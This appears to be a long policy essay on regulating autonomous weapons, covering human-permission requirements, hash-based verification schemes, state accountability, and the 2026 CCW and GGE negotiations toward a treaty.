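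The argument that there is no time to wait for a commander's permission is sound for a ship facing several fast missiles, where waiting could sink the ship. Supporters often apply it to attacks on people too, where it is much less convincing. A soldier on foot covers about 80 metres in a minute. Some soldiers will reach cover or fire before an officer answers, but many will still be there. According to Herald Business' *Future wars will be fought between AI-powered autonomous drones*, Fedorov himself expects the war to become one between autonomous drones, which a ban on autonomous attacks on people would allow.

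For other targets, the share a force loses by waiting for permission depends on how long they stay within reach. With 20 drones per officer, the force loses one target in six if targets stay for five minutes, and two in three if they stay for only 30 seconds. It can reduce these losses by letting the drone approach while the officer decides. A drone that spots a truck two kilometres away needs 72 seconds to reach it at 100 km/h, so an officer who answers within a minute causes no delay.

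Ukraine's experience also suggests that most of the benefit so far has come from better guidance after a person has chosen the target. The improvement in hit rates that CSIS reported did not require the drone to choose its own target. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence likewise says that a human still decides whether to strike when its forces use AI guidance. A force with good terminal guidance and a permission requirement would probably beat one with neither.

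That could change as recognition software improves, because a drone that can search by itself could attack beyond the reach of any link. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027, NPR reports. Kramer adds that drone pilots have become prime targets, which gives armies another reason to remove them. The claim is therefore strongest for mobile targets deep behind enemy lines, such as missile launchers that fire and drive away. A government that requires permission for those attacks should expect some targets to escape, and its enemy may not accept the same limit.

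### Approval before launch

An officer can still permit many attacks without a link by giving permission before launch. Suppose an officer has a recent picture of a fuel depot 200 km away and approves an attack on it. The drone can fly there without contact and compare the site with the picture before it strikes. The officer has chosen the individual target, so this meets even the strict version of the permission requirement. But at 150 km/h the flight takes 80 minutes, so the officer needs good reason to expect that nothing important will change in that time.

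Approving a search is riskier, because the weapon then chooses the target. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, an article by Amir (2026), describes a Swedish drone that did this but relied on a human-drawn map. Such a map can keep the weapon out of a village, but it doesn't show who has entered the permitted area since it was drawn.

In the years after the 1991 Gulf War, engineers developed LOCAAS, a small munition that could fly up to 70 miles and search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it, partly because leaders feared it would hit the wrong things, especially if it searched a larger area or for longer, according to CNAS. A data link would have let an operator check the target, but would have added cost and new vulnerabilities. Better recognition software would reduce the number of mistakes today, but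 the risk of a mistake would still increase with the search area.

In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College study, Deveraux (2026) argues that humans are always in control of these weapons because they design them, assign their missions and decide when and where to use them. He would treat proper planning by trained staff as sufficient human judgement, and wants the Pentagon to add rules on who may authorise a launch, which targets and situations are allowed, and who is accountable for mistakes. Those rules would be useful, particularly his checklist of restrictions for each mission, but his description of control is too broad to replace a requirement for a commander's permission. People also designed the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia, trained it to recognise propane tanks and sent it to the petrol station, and none of them could stop it when Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student,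 ran for her life.

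## Checking that fielded weapons obey the rules

Two drones may have the same airframe, camera, computer and warhead but run different software. An inspector who examines only the hardware can't tell whether a drone needs an officer's permission to attack, or whether it attacks trucks or people. Even if the inspector checks the software, a technician can change it soon after the inspector leaves.

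Nuclear inspectors have dealt with an easier version of this problem. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they had to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how experts told them apart by measuring neutrons. No comparable instrument exists for software. Researchers are learning to trace how a neural network reaches its outputs, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

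A ban on all armed drones would avoid the problem, because inspectors can see bomb bays and weapon mounts. But around 40 countries already own such drones, and the German physicist Jürgen Altmann does not expect them to give these up soon (*Verification Is Possible*, 2024). He had earlier worked out an alternative with Mark Gubrud, then at Princeton.

### The Gubrud and Altmann scheme

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, accepted that inspectors cannot realistically prove that a weapon has no hidden autonomous mode. They proposed checking after an attack whether a human had ordered it. The paper, written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, sets out roughly these steps:

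1. The operator's console records the video and data that the operator saw, the commands, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. Both people keep their codes in physical keys, and the weapon will not work without them.
2. A "glass box" at the console, so called because its design is public, stores a hash of this record and the time of the firing command.
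3. Another glass box on the weapon detects the shot and stores its time, with a hash of the weapon's own data. The console also sends its hash and time stamp to the weapon.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically, check that the boxes work and copy the hashes. The state keeps the records themselves.
5. If a question arises about an attack, the organisation asks for the record, computes its hash again and compares the two.

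A hash is a short code computed from a file. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody has a practical way to find two files with the same code. A state that hands over the hash of a record therefore commits itself to one version of that record without revealing it.

Suppose inspectors ask in December about Lt Col Berg's attack on 12 June. The battalion hands over the picture, the radar signal and the approval that Berg gave 40 seconds after the request. If somebody has since replaced the picture with one that shows no people, its hash will not match the stored one. The time stamps should also show that the command came before the attack. Berg's munition destroyed itself, so Altmann would have it send its data before impact to the control station, which would store both hashes.

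The scheme needs two refinements. A hash does not hide a short, predictable file, because an intelligence service could hash every plausible combination of officer, place and time until one matched. The console should therefore add a long random number to each record. Gubrud and Altmann also want states to be able to reveal only selected details, but an inspector needs the whole file to check a single hash. Hashing the video, the commands and the identities separately would let a state reveal one without the others.

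The idea of committing to military data in this way is older than the debate on autonomous weapons. According to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), the physicist Richard Garwin proposed it in 1990 for declaring NATO and Soviet conventional forces in Europe.

In the 2013 version, only the treaty organisation could ask for a record, and only with sufficient evidence of a violation. Altmann's 2024 version also allows random requests, with a delay of months so that the information no longer matters to the fighting. This is a significant improvement because random requests, unlike challenges, don't require anyone to make an accusation. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections, but none has taken place, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

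Random requests can also catch fairly rare violations. If 1% of recorded attacks broke the rules and their records revealed it, 100 random requests would have a 63% chance of finding at least one, and 300 would have a 95% chance.

### How a state could still cheat

Altmann acknowledges that nobody has studied cheating systematically. The most obvious method is to create a false record from the start. A hash shows that nobody has changed the record since the console sealed it, but not that the record was true. For example, software could choose every target while a soldier pressed the button for the camera, and the files would show nothing wrong.

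A state could also use weapons it never registered. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) discusses a drone developer's claim that ten Ukrainian drones cut their links near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. Kyiv has not confirmed the claim. Outsiders have little to check it against, because such drones may leave no operator logs or video, and glass boxes would help only if the drones carried them.

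Altmann considers the extra cost negligible compared with the cost of developing and maintaining remotely operated weapons. That is plausible for a Reaper but less so for a small attack drone. A Ukrainian targeting module that costs from $150 adds 10–20% to the price of a drone, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. A glass box at that price would add about as much. Inspectors also cannot visit millions of drones that explode on use. For these weapons, it makes more sense to put the boxes at the consoles and count the drones as they leave the factory.

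A government might also claim that enemy fire destroyed the records, and sometimes this will be true. A treaty could require governments to store a second copy at another site within hours, and treat an unusually high rate of missing files as grounds for investigation.

People are probably the best source of evidence about hidden software. Gubrud and Altmann want national laws to require soldiers and citizens to report violations. They also expect a militarily useful autonomous weapon would need extensive testing, which is hard to conceal.

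Honest states worry instead that their records could reveal useful intelligence. Gubrud and Altmann write that a thief who stole the treaty organisation's database would find only gibberish, but the time stamps would be readable and would show how many attacks each console launched and when. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) makes a similar point about monitoring the computers that train AI, where better analysis lets the monitoring side infer more from apparently harmless data. Sealing the times inside the hashed record and delaying the downloads would reduce this risk.

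The scheme is also much better at checking the permission requirement than the ban on attacking people. An anti-tank drone that may lawfully choose its own targets has no operator's command to record. To check that it attacks only tanks, inspectors would need its software version, the target profile it matched and its last few camera images. A drone that explodes on impact has to transmit these beforehand, which jamming may prevent.

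### Inspecting the firing system and the wreckage

Mittelsteadt (2021) suggested in *AI Verification* that states open a weapon's firing system to inspectors and keep the rest closed. A checkpoint between the two would accept a firing command only from an approved human source, so inspectors could read a small program instead of the whole weapon's code. A command-permission program on its own processor is almost exactly such a checkpoint, which is another reason to build it separately. But inspecting that program would not reveal whether the closed part contains a target profile of people.

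Mittelsteadt would have inspectors keep a hash of the approved code and compare it at later visits. This works if the permission program rarely changes, but recognition software may change every week. Every legitimate update produces a new hash, so the state would have to register each version.

Looking for AI chips is simpler but less reliable. Kallenborn (2025) argues in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that the absence of a specialised chip would be strong evidence that a weapon cannot act autonomously. But Mittelsteadt warns that an ordinary processor may be enough to make a small drone autonomous, and the Harpy can find radars by itself without any AI. Finding a chip also proves little, because a drone that only steers itself to a target chosen by its pilot may carry the same one.

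*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests regulating physical features that outsiders can observe, such as size, weight and payload. To apply this to the ban, negotiators might limit autonomous drones to armour-piercing warheads. Inspectors could check this by looking, but such a warhead can also kill a person, and soldiers can swap it for another.

Kallenborn would focus on how weapons behave in combat and on what investigators can recover afterwards, such as flight logs, video and components. The drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia is a good test of this approach. Besides the missing antenna, Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of The New York Times' investigation, reports that nobody detected radio signals from the group of about six drones and that experts could read the terrain images and code in an unencrypted minicomputer. The experts said the code showed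 which kinds of target the drone had been trained to attack.

The code is the most important evidence because a missile flying to fixed coordinates may also lack an antenna, but it doesn't need software that recognises propane tanks. However, the minicomputers that reporters photographed came from two other drones, and the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. An army that wants to hide its methods will encrypt its next computers or make them destroy themselves.

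### What a state can check itself

A government can inspect its own weapons without worrying about espionage. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires parties that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to decide whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article does not prescribe a method or require them to publish the result.

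For an autonomous weapon, the lawyers should examine a specific software version under specific conditions, because approving the weapon in general would leave its next update unreviewed. They need the error rates in the intended terrain, an account of what happens when the link fails, and a list of every target profile, including dormant ones. Their approval should state where the weapon may be used and against which targets.

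Testing the permission program is comparatively easy. If testers make 300 attempts to fire without valid approval and the weapon never fires, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate under those test conditions is below about 1%. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, they need about 300,000 attempts without a failure. At one attempt a second, a simulator connected to the real processor could make them all in three and a half days.

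Recognition software is harder to test because results from one place may not apply in another. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) gives the example of a targeting model that was trained in forests and misidentifies vehicles in the desert. Tests should reproduce the terrain, weather and jamming that units expect, and include motorcyclists, surrendering soldiers and civilians near military vehicles. Testers should also pick weapons at random from a depot, since a manufacturer may take special care over its demonstration model.

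The army has to control changes to a weapon after testing it. The American YFQ-44A drone has switched between two companies' autonomy software mid-flight, Hindustan Times reports. A record of what was installed at take-off may therefore be wrong by the time of an attack, so each attack record should include the software version in control at the time.

Pentagon rules that took effect on 8 September 2026 require human review and approval of AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Developers must also record which AI models and versions they used. These general rules are useful, but a weapon should also reject any software that the testing authority has not signed.

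Auditors can then compare counts kept by different people. Suppose a depot issues 60 munitions and gets 12 back, so 48 are gone. The consoles recorded 41 attacks and crews reported five crashes, which leaves two munitions unexplained. If officers gave permission for only 39 attacks, two of the recorded attacks also need an explanation. The auditors should come from outside the unit and read a random sample of records in full, because the totals can match even if officers approved the wrong targets.

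### Signs of a breach

Most signs of a breach have an innocent explanation, so they are better grounds for requesting a record than for announcing a violation.

| Sign | Possible breach | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| More attacks than permissions | The weapon fired without approval | One permission covered a column of nine tanks | The limits in each permission |
| Approvals faster than a person can read | Software approved them, or the officer did not look | The officer had been watching the target before the request came | What was on the screen beforehand |
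| Attacks during a jammed link | The weapon chose its own target | A pilot had already locked on, the drone used a fibre-optic cable, or an officer approved a fixed target before launch | When the approval came and when the link failed |
| Reactions faster than a human's | The weapon was in automatic mode | A missile-defence exception applied | The mode and the type of target |
| More simultaneous attacks than the operators could control | Nobody approved individual targets | The drones followed preset routes to targets chosen earlier | How many officers were on duty, and when they approved |
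| Dead people far from any vehicle | The weapon attacked people | An operator chose them, or the weapon missed a vehicle | Camera images and the target profile |

Attacks during jamming were once stronger evidence of a violation, but both armies in Ukraine now routinely use drones that finish an attack without a link. Large numbers of simultaneous attacks are still useful evidence. In January 2026, Chinese state television showed one soldier controlling a swarm of more than 200 drones, according to Hindustan Times. If 200 drones attacked 200 separate moving targets within ten minutes, reviewing each target for 20 seconds would take 67 minutes in total, so at least seven officers would have had to work without a pause. If the records name only one officer, the attacks probably were not individually approved.

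Repeated very fast approvals are also stronger evidence of inadequate review than a single one. An officer may approve one target in two seconds after watching it for ten minutes, but an officer who approves 200 unrelated targets in two seconds each is not reviewing them.

### Who answers for an unlawful attack

The GGE's draft stated that people cannot transfer responsibility to machines, a principle that Stop Killer Robots (2026) welcomed. The principle doesn't specify which people are responsible. GIGA, a German research institute, argues that the law cannot assign responsibility for an autonomous weapon's unlawful acts because no single person understands or controls the system well enough to be culpable. This is a serious problem for criminal trials, but GIGA's argument leaves out state responsibility. Under Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything members of its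 armed forces do and may have to pay compensation for violations. Victims do not have to identify the officer or programmer at fault, although they may struggle to find a court that will hear their case.

Criminal responsibility is narrower because a war crime generally requires intent or knowledge. An officer who approves a strike on a school because the screen labels it a barracks has probably not committed one, but may still face discipline for carelessness. A commander can be guilty of ordering an unlawful attack, or of failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates that the commander knew or should have known about. A malfunctioning drone cannot commit a crime, so the rule about subordinates does not apply unless a person has committed one.

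Manufacturers may be liable for defective products or for hiding known faults. In the United States, however, military contractors have a defence if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them and they disclosed the dangers they knew about. An engineer who knowingly installs a hidden mode for unlawful attacks could be an accomplice to those attacks.

A good permission record helps distinguish these cases. Suppose Berg's munition kills a family at the farm. If Berg approved the attack despite a picture showing the family in the blast area, Berg bears the most responsibility. If headquarters supplied an old picture with a false time on it, the investigation should start at headquarters. If Berg approved an attack on a radar vehicle and the munition turned towards the farmhouse, investigators should question the testers and the manufacturer. And if Berg was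 answering three requests a minute because a superior had put Berg in charge of 30 drones, much of the blame belongs to the superior.

A record containing only Berg's name, the time and the word "approved" would make Berg look responsible in all four cases. Everyone else then has an incentive to keep the approval step because it protects them. If officials' account of the Minab strike is right, a signature would have identified who approved the target, but not the outdated database entry or the decision to cut the staff who might have noticed it.

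Gubrud and Altmann propose that a commander without enough information must hold fire, that an operator without proper control must refuse to use the weapon, and that neither can blame the technology afterwards. This strict rule would discourage careless approvals. But a junior officer may not be able to find a fault that the manufacturer hid, and may be punished for refusing an order. The rule would be fairer if the record also named whoever set the review time, the officer's workload and the confidence threshold, and whoever certified the software. Those people should sign for their decisions before the weapon enters service, just as Berg signs before it fires.

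## Getting the rules adopted and keeping them in force

No treaty bans autonomous attacks on people or requires an officer's permission before an autonomous weapon attacks. Governments had two chances to move towards such rules in 2026, when the GGE finished its report in September and the CCW's review conference met in November. Both meetings worked by consensus, and the text grew weaker in the final hours of each.

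### What the September report contains

The GGE officially adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The Chair had proposed that delegates "stop the clock", and according to Human Rights Watch, the meeting ended in the early hours of the next day. The core of the report is a "set of elements", provisions that a future agreement could contain. The report leaves open whether that agreement would be a treaty or voluntary guidelines.

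The elements do not include a ban on autonomous attacks on people. The ICRC listed the ban among the outstanding issues at a preparatory meeting the following week, according to the United Nations transcript. The limit on targets to military objectives by nature was already missing from the July draft and apparently was not restored, although the ICRC had asked for it in August. After the adoption, the ICRC complained that the text recalls general rules of IHL instead of giving specific guidance to the people who build and use these weapons.

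The permission requirement did little better. American and Russian diplomats had a requirement for humans to review military targets identified by AI before an attack removed from an earlier version, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which relays an investigation by The Washington Post. A duty to review a target is weaker than a duty to approve the attack, but a person would at least have had to check the software's choice before the strike.

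Other cuts weaken the permission requirement indirectly. Norway regretted that the text no longer requires a human to authorise material changes to a weapon's mission and target parameters. Suppose Lt Col Berg permits an attack on two types of radar inside a small rectangle. If the munition can add a third type or enlarge the rectangle by itself, Berg's permission does little to limit the attack. France wanted experts to return to this point and to the legal review of modified weapons.

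According to Human Rights Watch, the final version also drops references to the weapons' design and development, and covers only IHL instead of international law in general. Limiting it to IHL affects the case for a ban, because human rights law governs policing, and the spread of these weapons to police forces is one of the main reasons for banning attacks on people.

The report still characterises autonomous weapons, requires control and human judgement to keep their use lawful, and affirms that people cannot transfer accountability to a machine. But Türkiye put on record that the elements create no new legal obligations and that "must" in the text only reflects the obligations each state already has. If other governments read the report the same way, even its strongest sentences change nothing for a state that thinks it already complies.

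The Chair, Robert in den Bosch, called the outcome "a monumental result". Austria thought it fell well short of expectations and complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. IANS reports that the American and Russian delegations spent nearly 15 hours revising the document on the last day, each with about ten legal experts, nearly double the number many other countries had. The United Nations had switched its cameras off, and civil society observers had to leave the room. Small delegations that want to defend a clause in 2027 will need lawyers available to negotiate through the night.

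### What governments say they want

The preparatory meeting in September is a good source for governments' positions because they spoke for themselves.

| Government | View of the rules | What it wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Existing law applies fully, and there is no convincing case for new bans or restrictions | A GGE that remains a forum for discussion |
| United States | States should work out in more detail how existing IHL applies | Several years of work, with more sessions, expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice |
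| China | Supports developing rules for new technologies within the CCW | A mandate acceptable to everyone |
| India | Rules should not stigmatise technology or hinder legitimate research | More time for deliberation, and no parallel process elsewhere |
| Israel | The report does not prejudge the nature of any agreement | Further discussion in the CCW |
| Japan | Wants universal and effective norms that balance humanitarian and security concerns | Continued work in the CCW, with the major powers taking part |
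| Austria, Brazil, Ireland and New Zealand | Specific prohibitions and regulations are needed | A mandate to negotiate, with a binding agreement as the aim |

Russia gave the clearest reasons for opposing new rules. It argued that autonomous weapons have big advantages and could reduce harm in war, and that states should choose their own forms of human control. The United States was much warmer about the GGE's work in its statement and did not rule out a treaty. But on the last day of the September session, Le Poidevin (2026) reported that opposition from both countries was putting an agreement in doubt (*Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*).

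China said little and committed itself to almost nothing. Japan was also vague. In 2019 it had suggested focusing on weapons designed to kill people directly, but its September 2026 statement did not mention them. It wanted rules that could win consensus, which in practice means rules that Russia and the United States accept.

Singapore also hopes for binding rules, but it argued for going slowly because a premature treaty would hardly be effective if the countries most capable of building these weapons stayed out. Supporters of a treaty answer that waiting has not brought those countries any closer to joining. Mexico wanted to move straight to negotiation because technology is advancing quickly, and Austria said another round of deliberation would not settle the points still in dispute.

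On 29 October 2026, the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Magnus Løvold's reports are detailed but not neutral, because his newsletter belongs to Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty.

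Support in the General Assembly was already broad. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) reports 152 votes in favour of the first resolution in 2023 and 166 in favour of the second in 2024. The number of votes in favour has hardly changed since, but the 2026 resolution called for negotiations, whereas the 2024 one only set up informal consultations.

Counts of support for a treaty vary because they measure different things. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 countries were ready in September 2025 to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's draft, and that more than 70 were ready a year later. Human Rights Watch counted 76, of which 70 were among the 128 CCW parties (about 55%). By the middle of the November conference, campaigners counted 98 states in favor of a legally binding agreement (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States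 support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

None of these figures measures support for a ban on autonomous attacks on people or for requiring a commander's permission before an attack, because a government can vote for negotiations and then oppose both measures. Anyone drafting either measure should ask governments about its exact wording before relying on the 163 votes.

### The November conference

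Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a new protocol, or additional agreement, under the CCW. They wanted 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft by the end of that year's work, according to Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. Their proposal listed no prohibitions and would have built on the September elements. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable, with 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028.

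The conference opened on Monday 16 November with a dispute about who could speak. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) had reported that diplomats expected Russia to object to letting observer organisations such as the European Union speak. Russia then blocked the agenda, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported from the opening session. Russia's objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The conference never formally reviewed the existing protocols.

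Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the wording of the mandate through the closed meetings:

| Time | What the group would do |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing IHL |
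| Saturday, about 02:00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 03:30 | Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument |

Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. It also reportedly objected to the words "prohibitions and restrictions". According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, confirmed more diplomatically that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate".

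Under the final mandate, the GGE will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding agreement was still open, according to Anews. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, was less optimistic, saying in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy."

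Losing the word "negotiate" probably matters less than campaigners suggest, because under a consensus rule Russia could have negotiated for two years and then rejected the result. Losing the reference to prohibitions and restrictions is more serious. Anews describes the future instrument as one on applying and implementing IHL, alongside other possible measures. Existing IHL does not prohibit all autonomous attacks on people, so a ban would be new law, and an opponent can now argue that it goes beyond the mandate. Supporters will have to argue that a ban is one of the "other possible measures".

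A permission requirement fits the mandate better than the ban does. Its drafters can present it as a way to carry out the existing duties to verify targets and take precautions, and the September report already says that lawful use requires human judgement. The requirement is therefore more likely than the ban to be adopted in the CCW, but still unlikely, because the same governments have just removed a much milder duty to review targets.

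### The American route

A government can adopt either measure for its own forces without waiting for the Geneva talks. The most important test is in the United States, where President Trump ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. The deadline fell no later than late September, and IANS reported on 27 September that the Pentagon had not yet released a new version.

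The revision could tighten or loosen the policy. The Pentagon could define "appropriate levels of human judgment" by stating how many targets one approval may cover, which would turn a vague standard into something close to a permission requirement. It could also shorten the senior reviews or widen the exemptions from them. The April 2026 targeting doctrine, which includes AI-initiated actions, points towards less human involvement.

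Anyone comparing the new directive with the 2023 version should begin with four passages: the definition of an autonomous weapon, the exemptions, the power to waive reviews, and the rule for a weapon that cannot complete its attack as intended. A change to any of them could matter more than a change to the sentence about human judgement, which will get most of the press coverage.

A directive is also easy to replace. US law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when it modifies this one, but Congress does not have to approve the change. A statute would last longer, because a later administration could not repeal it alone. Legislators who want a permission requirement should specify who must approve what, and when. If a clause only makes humans "responsible" for lethal force, the Pentagon could treat a commander's approval of a whole day's mission as enough.

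Companies can try to impose limits by contract. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose and objected to a supplier deciding how the armed forces operate. It then declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

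The Pentagon reasonably argues that the government should set these limits, not its suppliers. Voters can remove a government but not a supplier's management, and a company that can forbid autonomous weapons could later demand something worse. This is a reason to pass legislation, but until that happens, a contract may be the only written limit more specific than the directive.

Anthropic's terms are a fragile limit because the Pentagon can turn to another supplier, and a weapon like the Harpy needs no commercial AI model. The terms also left many military uses unrestricted. IANS cites an earlier Washington Post report that the US military used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Even under a ban on fully autonomous weapons, software can propose targets faster than officers can check them.

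### Consensus, a treaty among the willing, or national rules

| | Consensus in the CCW | Treaty among willing states | National rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can block it | Any of the 128 parties | Nobody outside the group, if it decides by vote | Only the government or legislature concerned |
| Ban on autonomous attacks on people | Unlikely while Russia and the United States object | The most likely route | Possible, but the enemy need not follow |
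| Permission requirement | Perhaps, in general terms | Possible in detail | The quickest route |
| Major military powers | Take part in drafting | Mostly absent at first | Each decides for itself |
| How a state gets out | Notice of withdrawal | Notice of withdrawal | A new directive or law |

The main attraction of the CCW is that Russia, China, India, Israel and the United States all take part in it. South Korea and Japan both made versions of this argument in September. The argument is weaker than it sounds, because a CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it. Russia can stop other countries from adopting a protocol in the CCW even though Russia would be free not to join it.

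Before the conference, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots objected to states "weaponizing" consensus (Human Rights Watch (2026)). Their complaint is fair, but the consensus rule has some value because it produced a shared characterisation of autonomous weapons that both the United States and Russia accepted. The drafters of any other treaty can use that characterisation.

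Panama suggested exploring Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference to consider an additional protocol. Supporters may have that majority, since 70 parties already favour negotiations. This would prevent a veto on starting talks, but a state could probably still block their conclusion, because the CCW's practice of consensus would be hard to abandon halfway through.

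Willing states could instead negotiate outside the CCW, as they did for the Mine Ban Treaty after the CCW had agreed only weaker rules on mines. They could invite like-minded governments to a separate conference or ask the General Assembly for a mandate to negotiate. In 2024, Human Rights Watch favoured the General Assembly because every UN member can take part there and because it can consider human rights, ethics and the spread of weapons, which the CCW has tended to neglect.

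The Assembly decides by vote, so five governments could not block it. But its 2024 resolution left out treaty negotiations because a small number of states, notably the United States, vigorously opposed them. Supporters apparently preferred a large majority for a mild text to a smaller majority for a strong one. To start negotiations through the Assembly, they would have to accept the smaller majority.

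Governments that moved the work out of the CCW would also lose some allies. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but warned against such a move in September because parallel processes could deepen divisions. Brazil considers the CCW the best path but says its patience has limits. Many of the 163 governments that asked the CCW to negotiate might not follow a group that left it.

Singapore's objection is strongest here, because the countries most likely to build drones that hunt infantry would not join, at least at first. A treaty could still stop its members from buying such weapons, supplying the recognition software or allowing tests on their territory. It could also make members of a military alliance ask what their partners' drones are set to attack. But it could not protect a member's soldiers from an enemy outside the treaty.

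That difference suggests adopting the two measures in different ways. An army that requires permission loses some fleeting targets, but a government can reasonably accept that loss even if other governments don't adopt the rule. A ban on autonomous attacks on people is harder to accept on those terms, because the enemy may keep the weapon that the army gives up. Governments near a dangerous neighbour will want to know whether the ban binds that neighbour too.

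A weakness of national rules is that they differ, which Austria described as a "myriad of national approaches". One army's "approval" may cover a single tank and another's a whole valley. In their statements, the American and Indian governments both supported exchanging information about national practice, which would be a modest way to deal with this. Treaty supporters should use such exchanges to ask how many targets one approval may cover, when it expires, and what the weapon does if the link fails. Written answers would show where national rules already agree, and even evasive answers would be informative.

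Supporters can pursue these routes in parallel. They would probably do best to draft complete clauses on both measures during the GGE's 2027 sessions, adopt permission rules at home in the meantime, and agree privately on a date for starting negotiations elsewhere if the clauses make no progress. Without such a date, opponents lose nothing by waiting until 2028 and asking for another extension. In September, Panama argued on grounds of cost that the GGE should meet for no more than five days if it was going to repeat its old mandate.

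### When threatened states leave a ban

A ban also has to survive a crisis. The closest test is the Mine Ban Treaty, which also prohibits a weapon that attacks people without a soldier choosing the victim. Swissinfo counts the recent withdrawals from the treaty among several setbacks for humanitarian disarmament. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, decided to leave in 2025. Russia never joined the treaty and has laid mines on a vast scale in Ukraine.

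The governments that withdrew from the treaty banning anti-personnel mines argued that the danger from Russia had grown and that they could not give up a useful weapon that Russia kept. Opponents of a ban on autonomous attacks on people make the same argument, and the withdrawals show that it can persuade democratic governments with a long record of supporting humanitarian treaties.

The treaty banning anti-personnel mines lets a state withdraw with six months' notice, but a state that is at war when the notice runs out must keep obeying the treaty until the war ends. Ukraine therefore could not leave in the ordinary way. In 2024 the United States, which had never joined the treaty, agreed to supply Ukraine with anti-personnel mines. In 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations, which the treaty does not provide for. The limit on withdrawal was strictest when Ukraine most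 wanted to leave, and it failed to keep Ukraine to the ban.

The mine ban has not failed, even though five governments have left it. More than 150 countries are still parties, and most of them face no threat that mines would help with. The ban was of some use even when governments left, because they had to do so openly, after a public debate and with months of notice, which gave their neighbours and allies warning.

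A ban on autonomous weapons would probably be harder to keep in force than a ban on mines. A country that has destroyed its mines needs time to make or buy new ones, while one with 50,000 drones for attacking vehicles may need only a software update to turn them against infantry. It could stay in the treaty until the day before an invasion and break it overnight. But because it could act so fast, it would have less reason to leave early as a precaution. Inspection would largely determine whether this makes the ban more stable or just easier to cheat on.

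The rule that prevents a state from leaving the treaty during a war encourages nervous governments to leave while they are still at peace, as the five did. Dropping the rule would remove that incentive, but the ban could then stop applying six months into the war it was meant for. Keeping the rule is probably right, provided governments understand before they join that they are accepting a limit on how they would fight for survival.

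The rules could also let a state suspend the ban against an enemy that violates it first. Many parties to the 1925 protocol against chemical weapons reserved a similar right. This would reassure states that border Russia and give an enemy a reason to comply. But the evidence of a first violation will often be disputed, as it was for the Kargu-2 in Libya, so each side could claim that the other broke the ban first. The reason for the ban also still applies after an enemy breaks it, since a drone that cannot recognise surrender is just as dangerous to wounded conscripts whether or not their government broke the ban.

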